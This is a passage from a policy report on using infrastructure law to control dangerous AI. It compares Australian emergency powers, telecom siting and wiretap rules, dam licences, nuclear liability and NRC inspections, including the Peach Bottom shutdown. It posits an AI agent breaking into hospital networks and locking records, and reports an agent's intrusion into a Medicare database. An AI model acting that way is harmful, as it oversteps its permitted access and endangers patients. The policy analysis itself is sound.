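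Australia's Parliament attached binding duties to the designation itself and gave operators no new privileges in return, such as faster permits or earlier grid connections. An American president cannot create such duties by adding a sector to the list of critical infrastructure.

An independent review of the Act, led by Jill Slay, reached Parliament in March 2026 and found that more than half of survey respondents thought their obligations were unclear. Regulated companies have an interest in saying so, but the review also heard the less self-serving complaint that enforcement was too weak. It concluded that letting boards vouch for their own companies gave poor assurance. The department now proposes outside checks and would raise the maximum penalty for failing in preventive duties from 200 to 500 penalty units. The present maximum for a company is a few hundred thousand Australian dollars,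 far less than the £17 million in the British Bill.

The minister can also declare an especially important asset a "system of national significance", and the government can then require cyber exercises and vulnerability assessments. An exercise could in principle rehearse isolating a dangerous AI system. The department wants resilience plans for these assets to focus on keeping services running and restoring them, so a shutdown drill would have to be added deliberately.

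### Three emergency powers

CISC's *Government Assistance* describes the emergency powers as a last resort. A serious incident must have affected, be affecting, or be about to affect a critical asset. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security. Finally, no other regulatory system could deal with the incident practically and effectively. The minister can then authorize the Secretary, who heads the Home Affairs department, to use the powers in the table.

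| Power | What the government can do | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering direction | Make a company provide information about the incident | The information is needed to decide whether to use the other powers |
| Action direction | Order a company to do a specified thing | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
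| Intervention request | Have the Australian Signals Directorate work on the company's computers itself | The requirements for an action direction, plus a cyber incident, a finding that an action direction would not work, and the agreement of the Prime Minister and the defense minister |

The minister must consult the company before authorizing an order or an intervention, but can skip this for an order if the delay would defeat the order's purpose. Disobeying an action direction is a crime, and a company that obeys one is immune from civil lawsuits over what it did to comply.

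Companies have limited ways to contest the decision. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that the usual statute for reviewing official decisions does not apply, although a company can still ask the courts to rule that the minister exceeded the power. The Secretary must report each incident to a parliamentary committee, and the minister must give Parliament yearly statistics on the use of the powers. An independent inspector-general oversees the signals agency's part. No use of the powers is publicly known, so nobody outside government can say how quickly the process would run in an emergency.

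### An AI system attacks hospitals from Sydney

Suppose an AI agent running in a Sydney data center starts breaking into hospital networks across New South Wales and locking patient records. The developer rents the machines and can't regain control. A milder incident happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare database (So 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*).

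The minister could probably use section 35AB of the Act to have the agent's machines switched off because of the damage to the hospitals. A hospital with a general intensive care unit normally counts as a critical asset, and losing patient records at several of them at once would plausibly threaten social stability, though an attack on one clinic's booking page would not. Australia has no AI regulator yet that could stop the agent, so the minister could reasonably conclude that no other system offered an effective response.

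Section 35AB lets the minister authorize directions about a data center even if it is not itself critical, because the section also covers other assets in the listed sectors. A commercial data center belongs to the data storage and processing sector even if it fails the test in section 12F. The Secretary could therefore require its operator to identify the tenant and the machines involved, then order the operator to act.

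The minister can authorize an order only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the immunity comes with the order. An operator willing to unplug the machines voluntarily might therefore refuse to act until ordered, for fear that its tenant would sue. That refusal would presumably make it "unwilling", so the law would still work, but settling the legal questions could take hours.

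Proportionality would limit what the Secretary could order. Cutting the agent's machines off from the internet might end the attack and would spare the other tenants. An order to close the whole building would be harder to defend, especially if it also hosted hospital systems. If the operator refused or lacked the skill to act, the Australian Signals Directorate could step in, but it may perform only computer-related acts. It could disconnect or alter machines, but shutting off the building's electricity would probably require an order to the operator.

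### Where the statute is unclear

The biggest legal doubt is what counts as a "cyber security incident". Section 12M defines the term through unauthorized access, modification or impairment, and section 12N explains what counts as unauthorized. The Department of Home Affairs acknowledges that the definition may be uncertain when an automated system causes the harm and no identifiable person is behind it. It is also unsure how the definition applies to an AI system that has permission to operate but is then manipulated or gets out of control. For example, a hospital's own scheduling agent could begin deleting records without anyone having broken in.

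That doubt matters less for the minister's order because the 2024 amendments extended the emergency powers to the consequences of incidents more generally (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). A cyber incident is now required only for calling in the signals agency. The Secretary could probably issue an action direction even if lawyers disagreed about whether the agent's conduct was a cyber incident. The same uncertainty could still delay the reports that alert the government.

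The department proposes to settle the question by amending the definition to cover AI agents explicitly. But it does not want a general AI incident reporting system and would exclude ordinary model errors.

Stopping the model everywhere is harder. The Secretary might be able to direct the developer by arguing that its computers or programs are assets in the data sector, but the Act was not written to settle whether an AI developer belongs to that sector. Copies of the model in other Australian data centers could require more directions. The Act formally applies to conduct abroad, but its critical assets must be in Australia. A foreign company with no Australian staff or property could probably ignore an order.

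Like the British shutdown clause, the powers would not cover a model that helped someone design a pathogen, because this might not affect any critical asset. Unlike the British clause, which required a compromise to have already happened, they do cover an imminent attack.

Section 32, in the Act since 2018, also lets the minister direct an operator where some act or omission could be prejudicial to security. But the minister currently needs an adverse security assessment from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, and must exhaust other regulatory options, according to the law firm Ashurst's *Your Board, Their Rules*. The power might therefore suit a dispute over a data center's foreign owner, but it would be a poor tool for responding to an attack in progress.

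In 2026 the government proposed dropping the ASIO requirement and loosening the other requirement. It also wants new powers to impose governance-related conditions on companies and to restrict high-risk vendors. These could let it deal with a risky AI supplier before an emergency, but their purpose is national security, and a developer that is merely careless might not meet the test.

### Expectations for new data centers

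The government handles privileges separately from the SOCI Act. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it promised national principles for data centers, and Clifford Chance's *Australia's National AI Plan 2025* (2026) reported that projects meeting them might get streamlined approval. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) followed on March 23.

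Federal regulators will give priority to the proposals that most closely meet the expectations, and will not prioritise energy-hungry projects that don't meet them. Meeting the expectations is neither required for approval nor enough to guarantee it. The federal government was still working with the states on adopting the expectations in state processes.

Federal priority has limited effect when another body controls the slowest step. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) reports that the Western Downs Digital Park, an Anthropic-backed project in Queensland, passed its federal check on November 25, 2026, but still needed a decision from the local council.

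Most of the five expectations concern energy, water, jobs, and local research. The one on national interest includes security. Operators should protect sensitive and personal data, prepare for threats, and limit physical and digital access to authorized people. A well-run operator would probably take these measures anyway. They would help protect model weights from an intruder, but not from a developer's employee with legitimate access.

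None of the expectations covers model testing, reports of dangerous behavior or a way to stop a model. They also create no duties under the SOCI Act, and the document sets no penalty for a company that wins priority and then breaks its promises.

### Turning expectations into law

In July 2026 the government announced that it would replace the voluntary approach with mandatory standards. National Cabinet, in which the Prime Minister meets state and territory leaders, backed the plan in August. Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* describes the deal as streamlined approvals in exchange for binding sustainability conditions.

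A September consultation paper from the Prime Minister's department, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), calls data centers "critical infrastructure for the modern economy". The phrase has no legal effect there, since many data centers may fall outside the SOCI Act. The paper covers conditions for AI training in a separate chapter. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that the proposals would require data centers of 30 MW or more to cut their power use when the grid is under stress. Companies training advanced models in Australia would have to meet binding safety and security baselines and report defined AI incidents. Prime Minister Albanese has also warned that trying to legislate for every risk could mean Australia loses the investment altogether, so the baselines may be modest.

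The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes a different exchange, a permit for companies that train AI there. They would pay a fee, let Australian rights holders opt out, and comply with the data center expectations and other national-interest conditions. In return they would get legal certainty over copyright and help obtaining power sooner. The government could add a security or testing condition to the permit that would bind the developer directly. The value of this approach would depend on how much companies wanted to train in Australia, because they could instead train in a country with easier copyright rules.

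A duty that applied only to training in Australia would also miss models trained abroad, presumably including the one behind the OpenAI agent. On November 10 the government announced a broader response to the Medicare incident. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) describes a dedicated AI safety regulator, rapid incident reporting and independent evaluations of models, with legislation expected in early 2027.

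If Parliament gives that regulator the power to stop a model, it will need to decide how this power fits with the minister's, which is available only when no other regulatory system would work. If the regulator's power is weak or slow, officials could end up arguing about who should act while the hospitals are still under attack.

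## Telecommunications: rights to build, wiretap duties and network security

If an Australian minister ordered an AI system stopped, the minister would have to rely on an operator that had probably never prepared for the order. American telephone companies, by contrast, have had to build wiretap access for the authorities into their networks since 1994. In 2024 it emerged that Chinese hackers had reached some of the systems involved. Telephone companies also have stronger rights to build than data center operators do. These rights and duties mostly come from separate laws, so a company that neglects its duties can still put up towers. Undersea cables are the main exception.

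### Towers that a town can't refuse

A mobile carrier that wants to build a tower needs local approval, just as the operator of the 500 MW campus does, but a federal law protects the carrier. Section 704 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, now 47 U.S.C. 332(c)(7), leaves the decision with the town and restricts how the town makes it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Siting of Wireless Communications Facilities* (2012) explains that a town may not prohibit service altogether or discriminate unreasonably between carriers that offer equivalent services, though it may treat towers differently if they raise different visual or safety concerns. The town must decide within a reasonable time and put any refusal in writing, supported by substantial evidence, and the carrier can challenge the refusal in court.

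The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, has defined a reasonable time for deciding an application as 60, 90 or 150 days, depending on the kind of installation. A carrier whose application is still pending after that usually has to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* reports that the FCC is considering approving such applications automatically, and that cities and counties oppose the change.

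Congress went further for existing towers in section 6409 of the 2012 Spectrum Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Wireless facilities deployment*, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a change that does not substantially alter the structure's physical dimensions. If data centers had the same right, a county that had approved a campus could not refuse new equipment that left the buildings much the same size.

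The 1996 law does tie one building right to a safety standard. A town may not refuse a tower because of its radio emissions if the tower meets the FCC's emission limits. Congress could write a similar rule for data centers, barring counties from refusing a site over fears about AI if the developer meets a federal standard for securing and testing its models. That protection would give developers a reason to meet the standard. The drawback is that towns cannot set stricter limits if the federal ones are out of date. The FCC adopted its emission limits in 1996, and in 2021 a federal appeals court found that it had not adequately explained its decision to keep them.

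Neither siting law makes a carrier's rights depend on the security of its network, and the federal government is still expanding those rights. In September 2026 the FCC voted to ease environmental reviews for towers (Stine, *FCC Eases Environmental Policy for Communications Towers*, 2026). A bill in Congress would exempt changes to existing towers from some environmental and historic preservation reviews (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025*, 2026).

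### Team Telecom's agreements

Federal officials have had more success asking for security measures when a company needs a license. The FCC licenses undersea cables and international telephone services. If a foreign owner holds 10% or more of an applicant, the FCC generally refers the application to a committee of security agencies known as Team Telecom. The attorney general chairs the committee, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security are members.

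If Team Telecom thinks it can manage the risk, it negotiates a national security agreement with the company. The FCC then makes compliance a condition of the license.

The Pacific Light cable shows how much the committee can get. Google and Facebook (now Meta) helped finance the cable, which was to link the United States with Taiwan, the Philippines and Hong Kong. In 2020 Team Telecom recommended refusing the Hong Kong link because a significant investor belonged to a large Chinese telecommunications group, according to the Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Deny Pacific Light Cable Network System's Hong Kong*. The companies dropped that link. The Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable* announced the agreements they signed in 2021, which were meant to protect Americans' data on the rest of the cable. The agreements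 required the companies to assess the risk to sensitive data every year and to be able to restrict or stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours. Two companies that are now major AI developers have therefore already accepted a shutdown capability as a condition of a license, though only for a cable.

Recent agreements also require companies to report security incidents, usually within 72 hours, and control who can access the system. Their broad definition of "access" covers reading or changing data and turning equipment on or off, whether in person or over a network, and would suit model weights quite well.

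The government has punished companies that broke their security commitments. In 2021 the FCC revoked the authority of China Telecom's American subsidiary to provide service, partly because it had not kept commitments it made in 2007, and gave it 60 days to stop. In 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million. T-Mobile had signed a national security agreement to win approval for its merger with Sprint, then failed to prevent or promptly report unauthorized access to sensitive data.

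All this leverage comes from the company's need for a license. A purely domestic carrier with no foreign owners seldom has to negotiate with Team Telecom, and an AI data center needs no comparable federal license, whoever its investors are.

### A faster license for a more secure cable

In June 2026 the FCC turned these agreements into something close to a standing offer. Under the new rules, a cable company can normally skip Team Telecom's review if it certifies that it meets high security standards and agrees to continuing oversight (FCC, 2026).

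Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026) lists ten standards. Several concern owners, lenders, customers and senior staff with ties to a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia. The company must also adopt enhanced cyber and physical security, report specified incidents within 72 hours and accept inspections by the FCC and Team Telecom. Team Telecom has 30 days to object. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026) says an objection must rest on credible concerns specific to the applicant or cable.

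The bargain lasts as long as the license. In a draft of its order *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), the FCC describes applicants as "voluntarily entering into mitigation by rule". It would make the license conditional on meeting the ten standards and might revoke it for serious violations. After a lesser violation, the company could lose its exemption the next time it applies.

The company's reward is fairly modest, since an ordinary referral allows 120 days for the initial review and Team Telecom had already been getting faster. If companies accept ten standards to save a few months, AI developers might accept security terms for an earlier grid connection, which can save them years. But to qualify, a cable company must already hold a cable license with a mitigation agreement attached or, from 2028, one granted through the new process. The offer therefore mostly benefits companies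 that have been through the long review once, so it is weak evidence of what a newcomer would accept.

The rules are also new. In July 2026, most were still waiting for approval from the White House budget office, and the FCC (2026) had not yet announced when they would take effect.

Cable companies that want faster review must meet a higher security standard, but the FCC also sets a minimum for everyone. In the Federal Register's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), it requires applicants and existing licensees to certify that they have a plan for managing cyber and physical risks. It is now considering further conditions for all licensees. The trade group INCOMPAS (2026) asks it to avoid duplicating existing rules, and not to make cable licensees police other companies that own or run equipment on their cables. If the FCC made all ten standards compulsory,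 companies would no longer be offering anything extra in return for faster review. However, precautions that justify faster review for some cables are probably worth requiring for all.

Some of the new terms may reach data centers. The equipment that joins an undersea cable to the land network used to sit near the beach, but companies now often put it in data centers far inland. Greenberg Traurig expects the compliance burden to spread into those data centers' contracts for renting out space. If the example campus hosted such equipment, its operator might have to screen staff with physical access to it, but the rule would not cover the AI servers in the next hall.

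### The 1994 wiretap law

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) is the closest American precedent for making AI companies build in a mechanism that officials can use. Police used to tap a phone by attaching equipment to the line. As digital networks made this harder, Congress made carriers responsible for keeping wiretaps possible.

A carrier must be able to intercept a particular customer's communications, identify who is calling whom, and deliver this information to the government. It must do this unobtrusively and protect everyone else's privacy. If detectives get a court order for a suspect's calls, they serve it on the carrier, a carrier employee activates the tap, and the network sends a copy of the calls to their agency. Section 105 of the act does not let an agency switch on a tap by itself from outside.

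Congress also barred agencies from dictating the design of a carrier's equipment, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. Carriers need not decrypt messages that customers encrypted themselves. An AI shutdown law could similarly require that a model stop within a certain time and leave the engineering to the company.

The government paid for part of the work. Congress authorized $500 million to upgrade equipment that carriers had installed by January 1, 1995, and the FBI spent much of the money on software licenses from the companies that made the switches. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. The act did not offer them rights to build towers or other facilities. Even with the money, the work took years longer than planned, and the FCC extended the original 1998 deadline.

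Enforcement is rather weak on paper. The attorney general can ask a court to order compliance, but the court must first find that compliance is reasonably achievable and that the law enforcement agency has no reasonable alternative. The court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is a small sum for a national carrier. The FCC can separately enforce its rules under the act.

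CALEA has lasted partly because Congress let its coverage expand. Its definition of a carrier includes a service that replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service, if the FCC finds that covering it is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used this clause to cover broadband providers and internet calling services that connect to the phone network. A law about AI developers would need a similar clause, since nobody can be sure what kind of company will run the most dangerous systems in ten years.

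### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 it emerged that a Chinese state-sponsored group that investigators call Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone networks. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) says the group breached at least eight American communications companies in a campaign that affected dozens of countries. *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, says the attacks gave the hackers access to lawful wiretap and data requests under CALEA. Such requests could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching.

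CALEA required every carrier to have a system that was unusually valuable to spies, but it probably did not cause the break-ins. The hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and they would have wanted to get into telephone companies anyway.

A Greek case is clearer evidence that a wiretap function can be dangerous in itself. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's, by activating the wiretap functions in the company's Ericsson switches. Those functions had arrived with an upgrade, although Vodafone Greece had not bought the software needed to use them lawfully.

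A saboteur could use a shutdown mechanism to switch off a service that hospitals depend on, though a spy could not use it to eavesdrop. Remote access for outside evaluators could be worse, because someone who took it over might be able to copy the model. Section 105's requirement for a company employee to act is a sensible precaution for both. It would slow an emergency shutdown a little, and it would not help against an intruder who had already taken control of the equipment, as the one in Greece had.

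### A security duty that lasted ten months

CALEA requires carriers to make wiretaps possible, but it contains little about defending the rest of the network. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the FCC tried to base a duty to defend the network on section 105, which requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" happens only with lawful authorization. The FCC reasoned that a carrier therefore had to keep out anyone without that authorization, and was unlikely to manage this without basic measures such as changing default passwords and using multifactor authentication.

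The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules requiring a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite providers, to adopt security plans.

The FCC, under a new chairman, withdrew both on November 20, 2025, after the carriers' trade groups petitioned against the ruling. The vote was along party lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon* (2025).

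The legal case for the reversal is fairly strong. The words "switching premises" cover only part of a network, yet the January ruling required security measures across the whole company. Courts read "interception" to mean capturing a communication in transit, which excludes stored data. The FCC also concluded that only the courts could enforce the act directly, and that it would have to write rules before punishing anyone. Under these arguments, the FCC could still adopt a narrower rule after public comment, but it has not proposed one.

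The FCC's practical argument is weaker. It said that cooperation was working better than mandates, and that carriers had agreed to patch their equipment faster and share more information about threats. But by its own account, the hackers had exploited known flaws, which a duty to patch is meant to fix. Commissioner Gomez argued in her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), that Salt Typhoon had shown companies have few incentives to fix such weaknesses. The FCC pointed to state data-protection laws, disclosure rules for public companies and voluntary standards as the remaining safeguards. Carriers therefore still have a legal duty to make wiretaps possible, but no general FCC rule sets a standard for protecting the network around them.

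Attempts to read AI security duties into an older statute would probably run into the same trouble, because a law written for another purpose seldom has the right wording and a new majority can drop the interpretation in a single vote.

### Britain's separate laws

British network companies have stronger building rights than American ones in some respects. A company that Ofcom has granted powers under the Electronic Communications Code can install equipment along public roads. If a private landowner refuses a mast or cable, the company can ask a tribunal to impose an agreement. The tribunal can do so if money would adequately compensate the landowner and the public benefit outweighs the harm. A 2017 reform required tribunals to ignore the land's value as a telecommunications site when setting the rent, which pushed many rents down.

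The conditions attached to these powers are about land. For example, a company must set aside money to pay for removing its equipment if it loses its powers. A landowner cannot have a mast removed on the grounds that the network it serves is insecure.

Parliament has had chances to link building rights to security duties. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers both, but the duties, such as a ban on easily guessed default passwords, apply to makers and sellers of consumer devices, while the rights go to network companies.

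The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires network companies to identify and reduce the risk of security compromises, prepare for them, and tell Ofcom about serious ones. These duties cover the whole network, so British carriers could not make the argument about switching premises that helped to defeat the FCC's ruling. They also apply whether or not a company has powers under the Code. Ofcom can order tests, interview staff and inspect premises. It can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, or £100,000 a day while a breach continues. A detailed code of practice gives the largest companies the earliest deadlines and expects less of the smallest.

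The act also lets ministers restrict a supplier's equipment on national security grounds, a power like the one the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create for data centers. Ministers used the act's power against Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. In July 2020 the government announced that operators must remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, and estimated that its restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. It could not enforce this until the act passed. In October 2022 it sent legally binding directions to 35 network operators.

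The directions immediately banned new Huawei equipment in 5G networks and kept the 2027 deadline for removing equipment already installed. Operators had until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the network core, which routes traffic and holds the most sensitive functions. Ministers had first proposed a January 2023 deadline for the core.

The operators had to pay for this themselves. The United States also ordered smaller carriers to remove Huawei equipment, but it set up a fund to reimburse them. The first $1.9 billion was far too little, so Congress added about $3 billion in late 2024.

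Britain could allow seven years for removal because the danger was that China might one day misuse the equipment. A government that found a dangerous AI model in use at banks and hospitals would want it removed much sooner. Switching off the model might take minutes, but its customers would need a replacement.

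## Energy: licences, reliability standards and shutdown orders

American telephone companies mostly get their building rights from one law and their security duties from another. In energy, rights and duties are more closely linked. A company that dams a river receives both in a single federal license, and a nuclear plant can lose permission to run if its owner neglects safety. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed a plant for two years because operators were sleeping in the control room.

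### A dam license and the power to take land

A private company that wants to build a hydroelectric dam on a navigable river generally needs a license from FERC, the federal energy regulator. If a landowner won't sell land the project needs, section 21 of the *Federal Power Act* (1920) lets the license holder take it through the courts and pay compensation, a power that data center operators lack. Courts have also held that the license overrides most state and local permit rules, so a county can't use zoning to block the dam.

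In return, the company accepts every duty in the act, including keeping the dam in good repair, following FERC's safety rules and paying for any damage the dam causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Hydropower Licenses and Alternative Licensing Conditions in H.R. 6, 109th Congress* explains that agencies managing federal reservations, such as national forests, can attach their own conditions to projects there, and that fisheries agencies can require fishways, which let fish get past a dam. An agency might also make the company release water that the company would rather run through its turbines.

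The Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Federal Power Act* notes that FERC may not modify or reject these conditions. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that FERC must include the conditions for reservations even if it disagrees with them. The hydropower industry complained about the cost, and in 2005 Congress gave companies the right to a trial-type hearing on the facts behind a condition. Companies can also propose a cheaper alternative, which the agency must accept if it gives adequate protection.

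A hydropower licence under the Federal Power Act is probably the clearest American example of a conditional privilege, because the same document confers the privilege and imposes the duties. A dam company that can take private land under section 21 must also build any fish ladder its licence requires.

The division of labor would suit AI well, because the bodies that approve data centers know little about AI, just as FERC is not an expert on salmon. Congress could create a license for very large AI campuses. One agency would grant the land or grid rights, and a security agency would write terms on protecting model weights that the first agency had to include. This would work only if companies wanted what the license offered, and giving AI developers the power to take farmland would be extremely unpopular.

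Dam licences last too long to suit AI. NOAA Fisheries, the federal fisheries agency, says that FERC generally licenses each project for 30 to 50 years. During that time, FERC can usually change a licence only if the holder agrees or if it reserved the power to do so in the licence. Security terms for AI models could be out of date within two or three years, so an AI licence would have to be short or let the regulator update it.

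### Dam safety orders

FERC can order an owner to repair a dam or lower its reservoir, and it can fine the owner for each day of delay. If the owner knowingly disobeys a final order after having reasonable time to comply, FERC can revoke the licence after a hearing.

Revoking its license is a poor way to deal with a dangerous dam. In September 2018 FERC revoked the license for the Edenville Dam in Michigan, whose owner had failed for years to enlarge the spillways. The owner could no longer generate power there, but the dam still held back a lake, and responsibility for its safety passed to the state. In May 2020 the dam collapsed after heavy rain, and about 10,000 people had to leave their homes.

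An AI regulator could make a similar mistake. Revoking a developer's licence would stop its lawful business, but the model weights would still exist, and the regulator might have given up its right to inspect the site where they are stored. So the duty to secure the weights would have to outlast the licence.

### Limited liability for nuclear plants

In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited how much nuclear companies would have to pay the public after an accident. Companies had been reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them.

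The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of insurance for nuclear accidents. Owners must carry $500 million of private cover for each plant site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a 5% surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay victims more.

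In exchange for limits on their liability, nuclear plant owners must carry insurance, which the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* makes "a condition of the license". They must also give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, which makes it easier for victims to collect compensation. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

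Critics call the liability limit a subsidy. Japan's three-reactor Fukushima disaster has caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that without the law, victims might wait years for money or find that the company could not pay.

A liability limit like the one in Price-Anderson might appeal to AI developers who worry about lawsuits. But Price-Anderson is a limited lever for safety, because a reactor owner keeps the protection for as long as the plant operates, however badly it is run. The average site paid only about $1.5 million for its private insurance in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. An AI version would do more for safety if developers lost the limit for breaking security or testing rules. Even then, insurers would struggle to price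 a kind of accident that has never happened.

The shared second layer of nuclear accident liability coverage is worth copying. Every reactor owner would have to help pay for a competitor's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

### Resident inspectors

Nuclear safety depends heavily on the licence, which lets the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) station its own staff at the plant. These resident inspectors visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear employees' safety concerns. The NRC has about 150 of them, with at least two at each plant. They usually live nearby, so the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant employees and moves them after no more than seven years.

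The NRC started its resident inspector program in 1978 with 20 inspectors. The Three Mile Island accident sped up the program, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) warned that resident inspectors should add to visits by regional specialists, not replace them.

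An AI regulator could use resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. AI companies have started admitting outside evaluators by agreement, but a nuclear plant can't remove its resident inspectors. A resident at an AI developer could attend safety meetings, see which employees have access to the weights, and learn about incidents that the company would rather not report. Most of these inspectors would have to be based at the developer, since the operator of the example campus knows little about the models running there.

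Regulators can reduce inspections that the law still allows. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that it expects to cut routine inspection hours by 38%, though each plant will keep its two resident inspectors (NRC, 2026). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the industry's improved safety record as the main reason. The commission also decided to stop leading mock attacks on nuclear plants by 2028 and to observe while plant owners run the drills, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

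The industry's record may justify some of these cuts, but the inspections may have contributed to that record. A letter published in September by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked whether the NRC had properly considered the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which had two working reactors, paid $485,000 in penalties between 1970 and 1987, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989). In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw a reactor operator sitting at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had been pretending to sleep to fool the inspector. A year later the NRC fined the company $200,000 over a series of staff errors. Its review found that managers concentrated on compliance without fixing the causes of their problems.

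On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant were sleeping on duty. The office soon had inspectors watching the control room around the clock, and *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (Cowgill, 1987) gives their rota. On March 31 the NRC ordered the company running the plant to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours and to keep Unit 2, already off for refueling, shut down.

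The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that for at least five months, control room staff had periodically slept or neglected their duties, especially on the night shift. Their managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

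The NRC said it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and it treated that as an immediate threat to the public, though it did not say an accident was about to happen. Under the NRC's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, an order can take effect immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it. The company can ask for a hearing, but the plant can stay closed in the meantime.

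The order had no end date. Philadelphia Electric had to submit a detailed plan for safe operation, and the NRC's regional administrator had to approve it before either reactor could restart.

| Date | Step toward restart |
|---|---|
| August 1987 | The company submits a plan, which the NRC faults for not admitting that corporate managers had missed the problems |
| November 1987 to January 1988 | The company revises its corporate plan and reorganizes |
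| October 1988 | The NRC accepts the restart plan |
| February 1989 | An NRC team inspects the plant |
| April 17, 1989 | The commissioners vote 3 to 0 to allow a restart |
| April 26, 1989 | The NRC lets Unit 2 run at up to 35% of full power |
| August 4, 1989 | Unit 2 reaches full power |
| October 5, 1989 | The NRC ends the order's requirements |
| December 11, 1989 | Unit 3 returns to service |

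The limit on power was a good idea. In the NRC's *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989), the regional administrator told the company that it still had to show its changes worked in a running plant. Inspectors stayed around the clock as Unit 2 went from 70% to 100% power, according to the NRC's *Peach Bottom Unit 2 Authorized to Proceed to 100% Power*. The Philadelphia Electric Company's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Unit 2 Startup Report* (1989) puts the outage at 774 days, including refueling.

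The company replaced the plant's entire operations management chain, retrained the operators who stayed, and swapped the high-backed chairs in the control room for less comfortable ones. The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, its largest up to that time, but the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for plant changes and replacement power. Seventeen years of smaller penalties had not led the company to make changes like these.

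### What the inspectors missed

Peach Bottom is also evidence of the limits of resident inspection. In 1985 an inspector noticed one operator who seemed to be asleep, but the NRC learned how common sleeping on duty was only from the tip in 1987. After the shutdown, the NRC began allowing inspections without advance notice. An AI regulator would similarly need to protect employees who report problems, since its resident inspectors could easily miss something that happened on a night shift or in a private chat channel.

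Inspectors have lapses too. During the investigation, Philadelphia Electric's lawyer passed on a story that an operator had twice had to wake a sleeping NRC inspector (Gutierrez, 1987, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*). The story had gone through several people by then and may not be true.

The NRC also had no guidelines telling utilities which problems were bad enough to justify a shutdown (GAO, 1987). Twenty years later, security guards at Peach Bottom were caught sleeping on video. Lochbaum (2018) complains in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* that the NRC neither fined the plant's owner nor reduced the reactors' power. His comparison with the plant's sleeping operators in 1987 is a little unfair, because a sleeping guard does not leave a reactor unattended. But he is right that supervisors had tolerated the habit both times, and a company would have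 had little basis for predicting the NRC's response.

The Atomic Energy Act also lets the NRC take back a plant's nuclear material, or enter the plant and run it, if doing so is extremely important to public safety or national security. Taking the fuel stops a reactor for good, but seizing a developer's servers would not stop a model if someone else had a copy.

### Grid standards that the industry drafts

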